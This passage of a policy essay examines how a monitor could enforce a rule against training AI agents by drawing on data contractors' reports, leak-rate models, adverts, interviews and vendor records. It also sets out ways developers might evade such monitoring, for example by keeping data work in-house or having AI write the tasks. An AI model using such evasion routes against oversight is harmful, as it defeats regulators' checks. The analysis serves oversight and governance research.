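Contractors can also be wrong about why they lost their work. Reviewers check for AI use by looking for repetitive words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they are instructed not to tell contractors why they suspect it. They will sometimes accuse the wrong person, who may then sincerely believe they lost the work for another reason, such as a recent forum post.

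A grievance is a reason to check a report carefully, but it doesn't make the report false. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases. At least a third seem to have had a grudge, and at least 87% a moral motive. All of them drew attention to the wrongdoing, so people with grudges can be good witnesses. The study can't show whether they make more false accusations, because the lists leave out people whose reports came to nothing.

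Other accounts are complete inventions. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be an engineer at a food delivery company accused it of cheating its drivers, partly by giving each one a "desperation score". The post received more than 87,000 upvotes, according to PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral, then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*. The user supported the story with an 18-page "internal" document and a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge. Casey Newton investigated and found that AI had generated both, as he describes in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

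A similar hoax about agent training would be easy to write. Mercor and Surge AI have published detailed descriptions of their simulated workplaces, so a person who had never worked for either could copy the vocabulary, the number of files and the style of the rubrics. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will produce far more fabrication and concludes that intelligence officers will need to test their sources' reliability over time. A reporter can seldom test a contractor this way, because the contractor may have only one story to tell.

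### From a report to a probability

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that a certain client is training a general agent. (All the numbers here are invented.) A contractor then describes a model working in a simulated office that resets after each attempt. If such a report is 6 times as probable when the client is training a general agent as when it isn't, the report's likelihood ratio is 6. The investigator multiplies the odds by this ratio and gets 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

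Even a small risk of false reports can reduce the ratio a lot, which is why it may be as low as 6 for such a specific report. Say there is a 31% chance of receiving an honest report like this if the client is training an agent, and a 1% chance if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 31. Now add a 5% chance that somebody invents or garbles a report that sounds the same, whatever the client is doing. The chances become 36% and 6%, and the ratio falls to 6. If honest contractors never made a mistake, the 1% would drop to zero, but the ratio would rise only to 7.2.

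A second contractor now gives the same description. If the contractors haven't influenced each other or relied on the same source, their reports are independent, and the investigator multiplies the odds by 6 again, which gives 36 to 4, or 90%. But if the second contractor is mostly repeating what the first one wrote on Slack, the report adds little. Its ratio might be 1.2, since someone who worked on the project at least found the story believable. The odds are then 7.2 to 4, or 64%, and an investigator who treated the second report as independent would be far too confident.

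The starting odds matter just as much. If only one client in a hundred were training a forbidden agent, a report with a ratio of 6 would raise the probability to about 6%, and two independent reports would raise it to 27%. Offices that invite tips from the public can expect most of them to lead nowhere. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The number of awards isn't a count of true tips, because the commission pays only for tips that lead to large penalties, often years later.

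The calculation also treats everything other than training an agent as a single alternative. But a client that is only evaluating agents may need the same simulated office, in which case the report doesn't help distinguish training from evaluation. Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% probability of training, 20% of evaluation and 60% of unrelated work, and the report is six times as likely under either of the first two as under the third. Training and evaluation both rise to 40%, and a second independent report raises each to 48%. The probability of training can't pass 50%, however many such reports arrive.

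When testimony fits two explanations equally well, information from other sources can help decide between them. For example, Barber and Denain heard an estimate that requests for training outnumber those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, though it describes a market in which training agents is legal.

### Estimating how often secrets leak

The investigator in this example had a report to weigh. Whether anyone would report a covert project in the first place is a separate question, and there is little data on it. The best-known estimate comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to know how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, assumed that every conspirator has the same small chance *p* of leaking the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident.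 He also assumed that people leak independently and that a single leak exposes everything. With *N* conspirators, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks the secret in a year. To estimate *p*, Grimes took three real scandals and assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

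| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

If 30,000 people keep PRISM secret for six years, that makes 180,000 person-years. A 50% chance of at least one leak corresponds to an average of about 0.69 leaks, and dividing that by 180,000 gives 3.9 leaks per million person-years. Grimes's formula differs slightly and gives 4.09.

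Grimes used this rate, the lowest of the three, so that his estimates would favor the conspirators. Even at that rate, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

### Objections to the leak rate

Within days, a commenter on the journal's website criticized the paper in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). The commenter noticed that in some of Grimes's graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time when the number of conspirators was shrinking, and compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes fixed the equations that March in a *Correction* (2016), and his results for a constant number of conspirators stayed the same.

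The corrected formula still limits the expected number of leaks to one a year, however many people know the secret, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Even a conspiracy of a billion people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This limit makes little difference when leaks are rare, but it matters for a large project whose members are likely to talk.

The data are a bigger weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire workforce, when the number involved could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate among them was about 1 in 2,400 a year, a hundred times Grimes's figure. Grimes acknowledges that he used upper limits, which he chose deliberately because a larger headcount lowers the estimated leak rate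 per person.

In the fullest critique, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that the Tuskegee study was deceptive from its start in 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years, not 25. That would lower the estimated rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, a small change compared with the uncertainty about who knew.

Hagen's more important objection is that a leak often fails to expose anything. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also tried to raise the alarm. Few people paid attention until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. A contractor who has lost access to the task instructions may have no documents to produce, and may get as little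 attention as Klein did. Grimes's rate therefore measures how often people produce a leak that others believe, and people may talk much more often.

In the discussion under the paper, Robbins also complained that nobody could work out a general leak rate from three cases. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none, but the economist Richard Tol still thought them too few to support any conclusion. Grimes hasn't added any estimates since. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), a later paper on claims that the pandemic was a hoax, uses the same rate, converted to a weekly one.

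### A covert project with 3,500 workers

Grimes's rate is probably too low for data contractors, because a contractor who talks mainly risks losing the work, while Snowden risked decades in prison. The lawful projects also suggest a higher rate. Cox's sources for his account of Project Lily were documents and one of its hundreds of contractors. Several of the 3,000 to 4,000 people on Stagecraft talked to Business Insider, which is roughly 1 in 1,000 if "several" means three or four.

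The chance that a covert project leaks also depends on how many workers understand what they are doing. Grimes himself says that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count. If *q* is the share of workers who understand the project, and *p* is now the yearly leak rate of a person who does, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − exp(−pqNt)

This version allows more than one leak a year. Consider a project the size of Stagecraft, with 3,500 workers over half a year. If everyone understands the work (*q* = 1), Grimes's rate gives a 0.7% chance of a leak, and an illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 83%. If only 1% of the workers understand it, the 83% falls to 1.7%.

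| Workers | Share who understand | People who understand | Chance of a leak in half a year, at 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 100% | 3,500 | 83% |
| 3,500 | 10% | 350 | 16% |
| 250 | 100% | 250 | 12% |
| 3,500 | 1% | 35 | 1.7% |

So a team of 250 experts who all know they are training an agent is about seven times as likely to leak as a workforce of 3,500 in which 35 people know. Nobody has measured *q* for any real project, but it is probably much higher for people who write an agent's tasks than for people who label clips.

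Under a tools-only rule, a contractor who understood the work would also have to know that it might be illegal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which discusses how countries could check each other's compliance, identifies giving whistleblowers enough information to report signs of a violation as one of the difficulties to solve. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope of the wrongdoing. At least 90% were also insiders, and about four fifths of those insiders were executives or mid-level employees. A vendor's account manager fits that description better than someone who writes fictional emails at home.

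Grimes's rate of 4 in a million is an average over all NSA staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Multiplying it by a small *q*, such as 1%, would therefore count their ignorance twice. If 1% of the staff knew, the rate among them was 409 in a million. Applying that rate to the 1% of 3,500 contractors who understand their project gives the same 0.7% as before.

The Manhattan Project, which included the plant at Oak Ridge, shows how misleading a headcount can be. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* For a group that size, Grimes's formula gives a 56% chance of exposure within two years. If his rate applied only to the people who understood the project, and they were 1% of the total, the chance would be about 1%. The project leaked to Soviet spies but not to the public, and the formula can't represent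 that difference because it includes only one kind of leak.

Many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, as the philosopher David Coady points out in an argument Hagen adopts. In Beri and Baker's sample, continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the 19 cases where it had a known end. A client could receive its tasks and train the model in a few months.

Contractors still know about a project after it ends, so a leak may come later. If 350 people understand the work and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak reaches 83% after five years. That rate might change, because people forget details but may be more willing to talk after losing their jobs. Grimes suggests that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and disunity and so make a leak more likely. He had a more drastic kind of removal in mind than ending contracts,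 but the point may also hold for vendors that drop hundreds of people at once.

### What silence shows

Leak rates can be estimated only from projects that leaked. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares Grimes to a person who judges toupees only by the ones he notices, which are bound to be the bad ones.

This error can be large. Suppose 100 covert projects each have a 20% chance of leaking. About 20 will leak, and about 22 people will talk, because a few projects will have more than one leaker. An observer who knows only about those 20 projects will count 1.1 leakers per project, which is five times the true average of 0.22 across all 100. The figure of 1 in 1,000 suggested in Stagecraft has the same problem.

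Grimes's estimate has this error too, since he chose scandals that became public. His generous headcounts shift the rate in the opposite direction. He thinks they more than offset the bias, and he notes that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But we know about Watergate only because it came out. Nobody can tell which error is larger without knowing how many similar secrets have survived.

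Silence is also hard to interpret. The investigator described earlier gives a 20% chance that a client is training a forbidden agent. If half a year passes without a report, the drop in that estimate should depend on how likely such a project was to leak in that time. The estimate falls to about 4% if the chance of a leak was 83%, but only to 19.7% if the chance was 1.7%.

Leaks that never reach the investigator weaken the inference further. Suppose that all 3,500 workers understand the project but half of any leaks are lost, because they appear in a forum post that is deleted or go to a reporter who doesn't believe them. The chance that the investigator hears something falls from 83% to 58%, and the estimate after hearing nothing is about 9%.

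Workers' silence is therefore usually weak evidence that there is no covert project. An investigator could give it more weight if they knew that hundreds of workers understood what they were building, but finding that out would normally require talking to some of them.

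## How could a monitor use what workers know?

A tools-only rule would need a monitor, meaning a regulator or international agency that checks whether developers obey it. The monitor would learn little by waiting for contractors to come forward, but it could also approach them with questions. Researchers have published several plans for checking compliance with AI agreements. Most rely partly on human sources, though rarely on the people who write training tasks.

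### Human sources in existing plans

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. One is to encourage whistleblowers, and the paper cites a precedent from finance. In 2016 the investment bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds, and the three people who had reported the misuse received $83 million.

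Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews within a year, while most technical methods need years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, three of which depend mainly on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues trust human sources much less in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

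| Plan | Best use of human sources | Main weakness | Whom it has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Revealing hidden facilities | Secrecy and small organizations | Employees, contractors and local residents |
| Scher and Thiergart | Checking promises too loosely defined for technical tests | State surveillance of people who report | People working on AI development |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Detecting violations and attempts to fool the technical checks | A small, loyal group can keep a secret | Researchers, officials, data-center staff and suppliers |
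| Harack and colleagues | Open settings, such as academic research | A government can hide, select or threaten the people who know | Staff whom the agreement designates |

Wasil and colleagues mention contractors as people who might know about an undeclared facility. The suppliers discussed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* provide chips, energy and data-center equipment, not training tasks.

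This makes sense for the rules these plans mainly address, such as limits on the size of a training run. A contractor who writes rubrics knows nothing about a run's size. A tools-only rule is different because it concerns what a model learns to do. The closest example in the four plans comes from Harack and colleagues, who mention a possible ban on reinforcement learning that produces agents able to plan far ahead. A satellite image of a data center can't show whether the chips are training an agent or a tool, but someone who writes the training tasks may have a good idea.

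Contractors may also outnumber the insiders these plans focus on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Project Stagecraft alone had 3,000 to 4,000 contractors. Each knew much less than an engineer, but nobody had picked them for loyalty. Harack and colleagues' doubts apply more to a secret government project, which would probably avoid commercial vendors.

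Work from 2026 still focuses on chips and researchers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner, and suggests whistleblower programs as one way to find hidden data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closer to a tools-only rule because it concerns the kind of research people do. It proposes anonymous reporting channels, interviews with researchers "and those close to them", and sting operations that offer people work on a fake covert project.

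### Societal verification

In arms control, societal verification is the idea that ordinary people could report treaty breaches. WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* recounts that Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman proposed it in the late 1950s under the name "inspection by the people". Citizens would report their own governments, and even their neighbors, to an international authority. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn later tried to secure legal protection for these "citizen inspectors". The proposal attracted attention at first, but politicians and academics then mostly ignored it.

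The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in the 1990s. He thought inspectors and satellites might miss a few hidden bombs in a world that had otherwise disarmed, so he wanted treaties to give citizens a right and a duty to report. In a text on the website of LASG, a disarmament group in New Mexico, he concedes that public attitudes would have to change first. Many people would regard reporting their own country's weapons to foreigners as treason.

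Later reviews focused more on technology. Bansak (2012) quotes a senior American arms-control official, Rose Gottemoeller, who imagined citizens detecting violations with sensors in their phones. NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* explores social media analysis and commercial satellite images.

Societal verification has little track record. No major arms-control treaty seems to have adopted Rotblat's duty to report. Specialists have had more success with public data. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial satellite images to find new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The best-known individual case would discourage most people from reporting. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave his photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel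 had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he hadn't revealed a breach of it.

Some critics doubt that more detection would help. *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022) discusses the impression that greater transparency would almost surely make the world safe from nuclear danger. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, argued that the political response to cheating matters more than detection, and pointed to North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite its treaty obligations. The objection applies just as well to AI, because a contractor's report is of little use unless somebody has the power to demand records or stop a training run.

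Loyalty should be a smaller obstacle for contractors than for Rotblat's citizens, because reporting a vendor is less like treason than reporting one's own government. But many contractors don't realize the significance of what they see, whereas a citizen who finds a hidden missile knows what it is. A monitor that asked contractors only to report violations would therefore miss most of what they know.

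### Following adverts and forums

Public material is the cheapest place to start. A small team could save vendors' adverts and forum posts every day. If these showed a vendor suddenly seeking people from one profession, the monitor would know to ask about that vendor.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that public sources might reveal rule breakers who aren't hiding. The monitor should also be careful about drawing conclusions from missing evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about using public information to detect AI systems escaping human control, recommends "absence analysis" only for initial screening, partly because it produces false alarms. If adverts for agent work disappeared after a tools-only rule took effect, developers might be obeying the rule, or vendors might be recruiting privately.

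### A reporting channel for contractors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a reporting channel for scientists whose government may film them and tamper with their computers. Employees would regularly visit a building that the monitor controls, and all visits could last the same length of time so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Such visits would be impractical for thousands of people working from home. For people under less surveillance, anonymous internet channels may be enough, according to the report. Contractors would still need to use their own phones to avoid vendors' monitoring software.

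Ordinary whistleblower hotlines are for reporting wrongdoing, which most contractors couldn't identify. A channel for contractors should accept plain descriptions of tasks, and the law would have to protect people who send them even if they don't suspect a violation.

The reporting channel should also accept anonymous reports. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, but that sample came from lists of notable cases, which probably favor people who gave their names. *Anonymous Sources*, by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, describes 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented in almost a decade. Sixteen of the 30 were about AI safety. The channel could give each person a code for logging back in, so that the monitor could ask follow-up questions without learning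 their name.

Rewards are harder to design. Large rewards encourage false reports, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when the monitor can confirm an allegation independently. But a single contractor will seldom know enough to prove anything, so few would be paid. The monitor could instead pay contractors their usual rate for an hour of their time, whatever they say. They would earn no more by exaggerating, though the monitor would have to check that they had really worked for the vendor.

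*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests letting employees check what their employer has told the monitor. This could work well for contractors. Suppose a developer had to file a short description of each project, and the vendor had to show it to everyone working on it. The description might say that the model proposes refunds for a person to approve. A contractor whose rubric gives points for issuing refunds without approval could see that the description was false, even without knowing who the client was. If the developer hadn't declared the project, contractors would notice that they had never received a description.

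### Asking about tasks

Wasil and colleagues suggest regular, in-person semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on the answers. Scher and Thiergart would hold them in neutral places. Interviewers should ask contractors about what they saw, because contractors' conclusions are often guesses.

| Ask | Instead of |
|---|---|
| Which programs could the model use, and what could it change in them? | Was it an agent? |
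| What did the files look like when you next logged in? | Did the environment reset for training? |
| What did you check before giving a point? | What was the model learning? |
| What was the longest run you saw, and when did a person step in? | Did it work on its own? |
| Who mentioned the client, and what exactly did they say? | Who was the client? |

The interviewer should let people describe an ordinary working day before asking any of these questions, since a question about resets could put the idea into their heads. Contractors from the same project should be interviewed separately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking whether interviewees have the knowledge their role requires. This could expose an impostor who had studied Mercor's published papers but couldn't describe the vendor's dashboard.

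Better lie detection wouldn't help much, because contractors are more likely to be mistaken than to lie. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends sponsoring research on better lie detectors, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't, because of the potential for abuse.

If the monitor wants to question hundreds of people, it can ask for much less from each. Harack and colleagues describe a theoretical ideal in which each person gives a single yes-or-no answer and the monitor sees only combined results. Randomized response, a survey method from the 1960s, would give people more protection. Each contractor secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether any one person's yes was true. Suppose that 130 out of 200 say yes when asked whether the model could change records without a person's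 approval. About 100 of them said yes because of the coin, which leaves about 30 yeses among 100 truthful answers. Roughly 30% of the contractors therefore saw such a model, give or take 13 percentage points.

### From a tip to the vendor's records

Suppose that, under a tools-only law, one of the pharmacists in the invented simulated-hospital project reports the project through the channel. She adds that the model changes prescriptions. She knows who the vendor is but not who the client is.

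The monitor checks its saved adverts and finds that the vendor was looking for hospital pharmacists in February. It then invites anyone who has worked on health projects to an interview. One person who comes forward wrote patient files, and another wrote tasks. Neither has met the pharmacist, but both describe the same software, so somebody is probably training or testing an agent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification. The monitor asks the vendor whether any of its health projects involve a model that can change records. The vendor replies that one does, but that the client is only evaluating a tool. This could be true, so the monitor moves to the next stage, a focused investigation. It requests the vendor's records of every health project from the past year, because a request about the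 simulated hospital alone would suggest that one of its pharmacists had talked.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Who the client is and whether it bought exclusive rights |
| All versions of the instructions | Whether the witnesses described the tasks correctly |
| Acceptance rules | Whether the model had to succeed sometimes |
| Delivery log | How many tasks the client received, and in how many batches |
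| Payroll totals | Whether the other records leave out part of the workforce |

A vendor could forge some of these records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that forging financial documents is harder when insiders may report it. If the payroll listed 12 pharmacists but witnesses remembered a chat channel with 300, the monitor would know that something was missing.

The records show that one developer received 2,400 tasks in five batches. It accepted a task only if its model succeeded at least twice in 64 attempts. A benchmark wouldn't need that minimum, so the developer was probably training a model. It might still argue that the finished product will ask a pharmacist to approve every change, and nothing in the vendor's files could disprove that.

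The monitor therefore has to question the developer. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, quotes Anthropic's statement that data work platforms are responsible for "engaging and managing data workers". Under that arrangement, the vendor would have the records of who worked on the tasks, but only the developer would know how it used the tasks. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that disclosures about where data came from are hard to verify without access to the entire training dataset. A tip makes verification easier because the monitor can ask whether 2,400 particular tasks were used in training.

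Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could prove what data, algorithm and settings produced a model without revealing them to outsiders. This would require special hardware and a data center that both sides trust, which they think could be ready after a few years of serious effort. Until then, the monitor would have to rely on the developer's own logs and interviews with its engineers. In this case, the contractors told the monitor which developer to inspect and which tasks to look for.

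### Could developers avoid the contractors?

A developer that knew about the channel could give the work to its own employees, as xAI seems to do with much of its data labeling. It would then have fewer potential witnesses, but they would know more. It would also struggle to hire people from hundreds of occupations without anyone noticing. Wasil and colleagues mention that a developer could also get around inspections by finishing the work in an organization that isn't registered as an AI developer.

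AI-written tasks are a bigger problem. Models already do part of the grading, and if they also wrote the tasks, a developer might need only a few dozen experts to check the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that automation could reduce the number of human witnesses throughout AI development. Contractors' evidence will probably be most useful in the next few years, so a monitor shouldn't rely on it as a permanent substitute for technical checks.

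### How many false alarms would there be?

If only a few projects break the rule, even fairly specific reports will usually point to lawful ones. For example, contractors' reports might lead the monitor to 53 projects, of which three break the rule.

This is manageable if the next step takes little effort and is accurate. If the monitor can use vendors' records to rule out nine in ten of the lawful projects, eight suspects remain, three of them guilty. But the records may be less informative than that, because the paperwork for a simulated shop like Surge AI's might look the same for a tool and for an agent. If the monitor can rule out only half the lawful projects, 28 suspects remain, 25 of them lawful. It could reasonably ask all 28 developers for an explanation, but it would be foolish to stop their training runs.

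### What about trade secrets?

Developers would reasonably object that even a harmless investigation reveals what they are working on. A monitor that collected the details of every vendor's orders would have a guide to the whole industry's plans, and hackers would want it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both sides agree in advance on which questions the monitor may ask. A contractor could keep the rubric private and still say that the model changed prescriptions. The monitor could also delete the details of any project it had cleared. Some secrets would still leak, and a government would have to decide whether enforcing the rule was worth the leaks.

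### Who bears the risk?

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation. Contractors would be easier to punish than most of those whistleblowers. The monitor could make contractors who report harder to identify by requesting records from randomly chosen vendors throughout the year, so that a request didn't mean anyone had reported anything.

If the monitor stopped a project, thousands of contractors might suddenly lose their income, including people who never spoke to it. Something similar may already have happened at Sama after workers described the smart-glasses footage. A tools-only law could require the client to pay contractors for a few weeks after a forced stop. Without that pay, contractors would have good reason to keep quiet and to resent anyone who spoke up.

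### Is it fair to use people who don't know they are witnesses?

Counting a vendor's public adverts seems unobjectionable, because the company wrote them for strangers to read. The case for using forum posts is less clear. Anyone can read them, but their writers were usually asking each other for help, and Du and Lease found that some resented reporters' interest in their forum. A monitor could fairly use such posts to learn that a project had paused, but it shouldn't keep a file on the person who complained or quote them in words a vendor could search for.

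Interviews raise a harder problem because they can be unfair to workers. Scher and Thiergart count unintentional leaks as a form of human intelligence, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that interviewees may reveal violations by accident. Relying on such accidents seems fair when the interviewee is an executive hiding a forbidden project, but it is much less fair to a contractor who earns $20 an hour, has hidden nothing and may lose the job because of the answers. Sting operations would be even less fair, since a contractor who accepted a fake job might not know that the work was illegal.

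The best argument for questioning contractors without explaining why is that an explanation could influence their answers. Someone who knows that the monitor is looking for agents may see signs of them where there are none. But the interviewer could tell contractors at the start that their answers might help a regulator investigate the client, without saying which features matter. After the interview, the monitor could explain the rest and let them withdraw their answers, though it would lose some evidence this way.

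Contractors also have their own interest in knowing what their work is for. The screenwriter who recorded himself over rattling pans might have been happy to improve a chatbot's speech recognition but unwilling to help build an agent that makes phone calls by itself. Showing every contractor the client's description of the project would let them decide whether to take part, and would also make their accounts more useful to a monitor.
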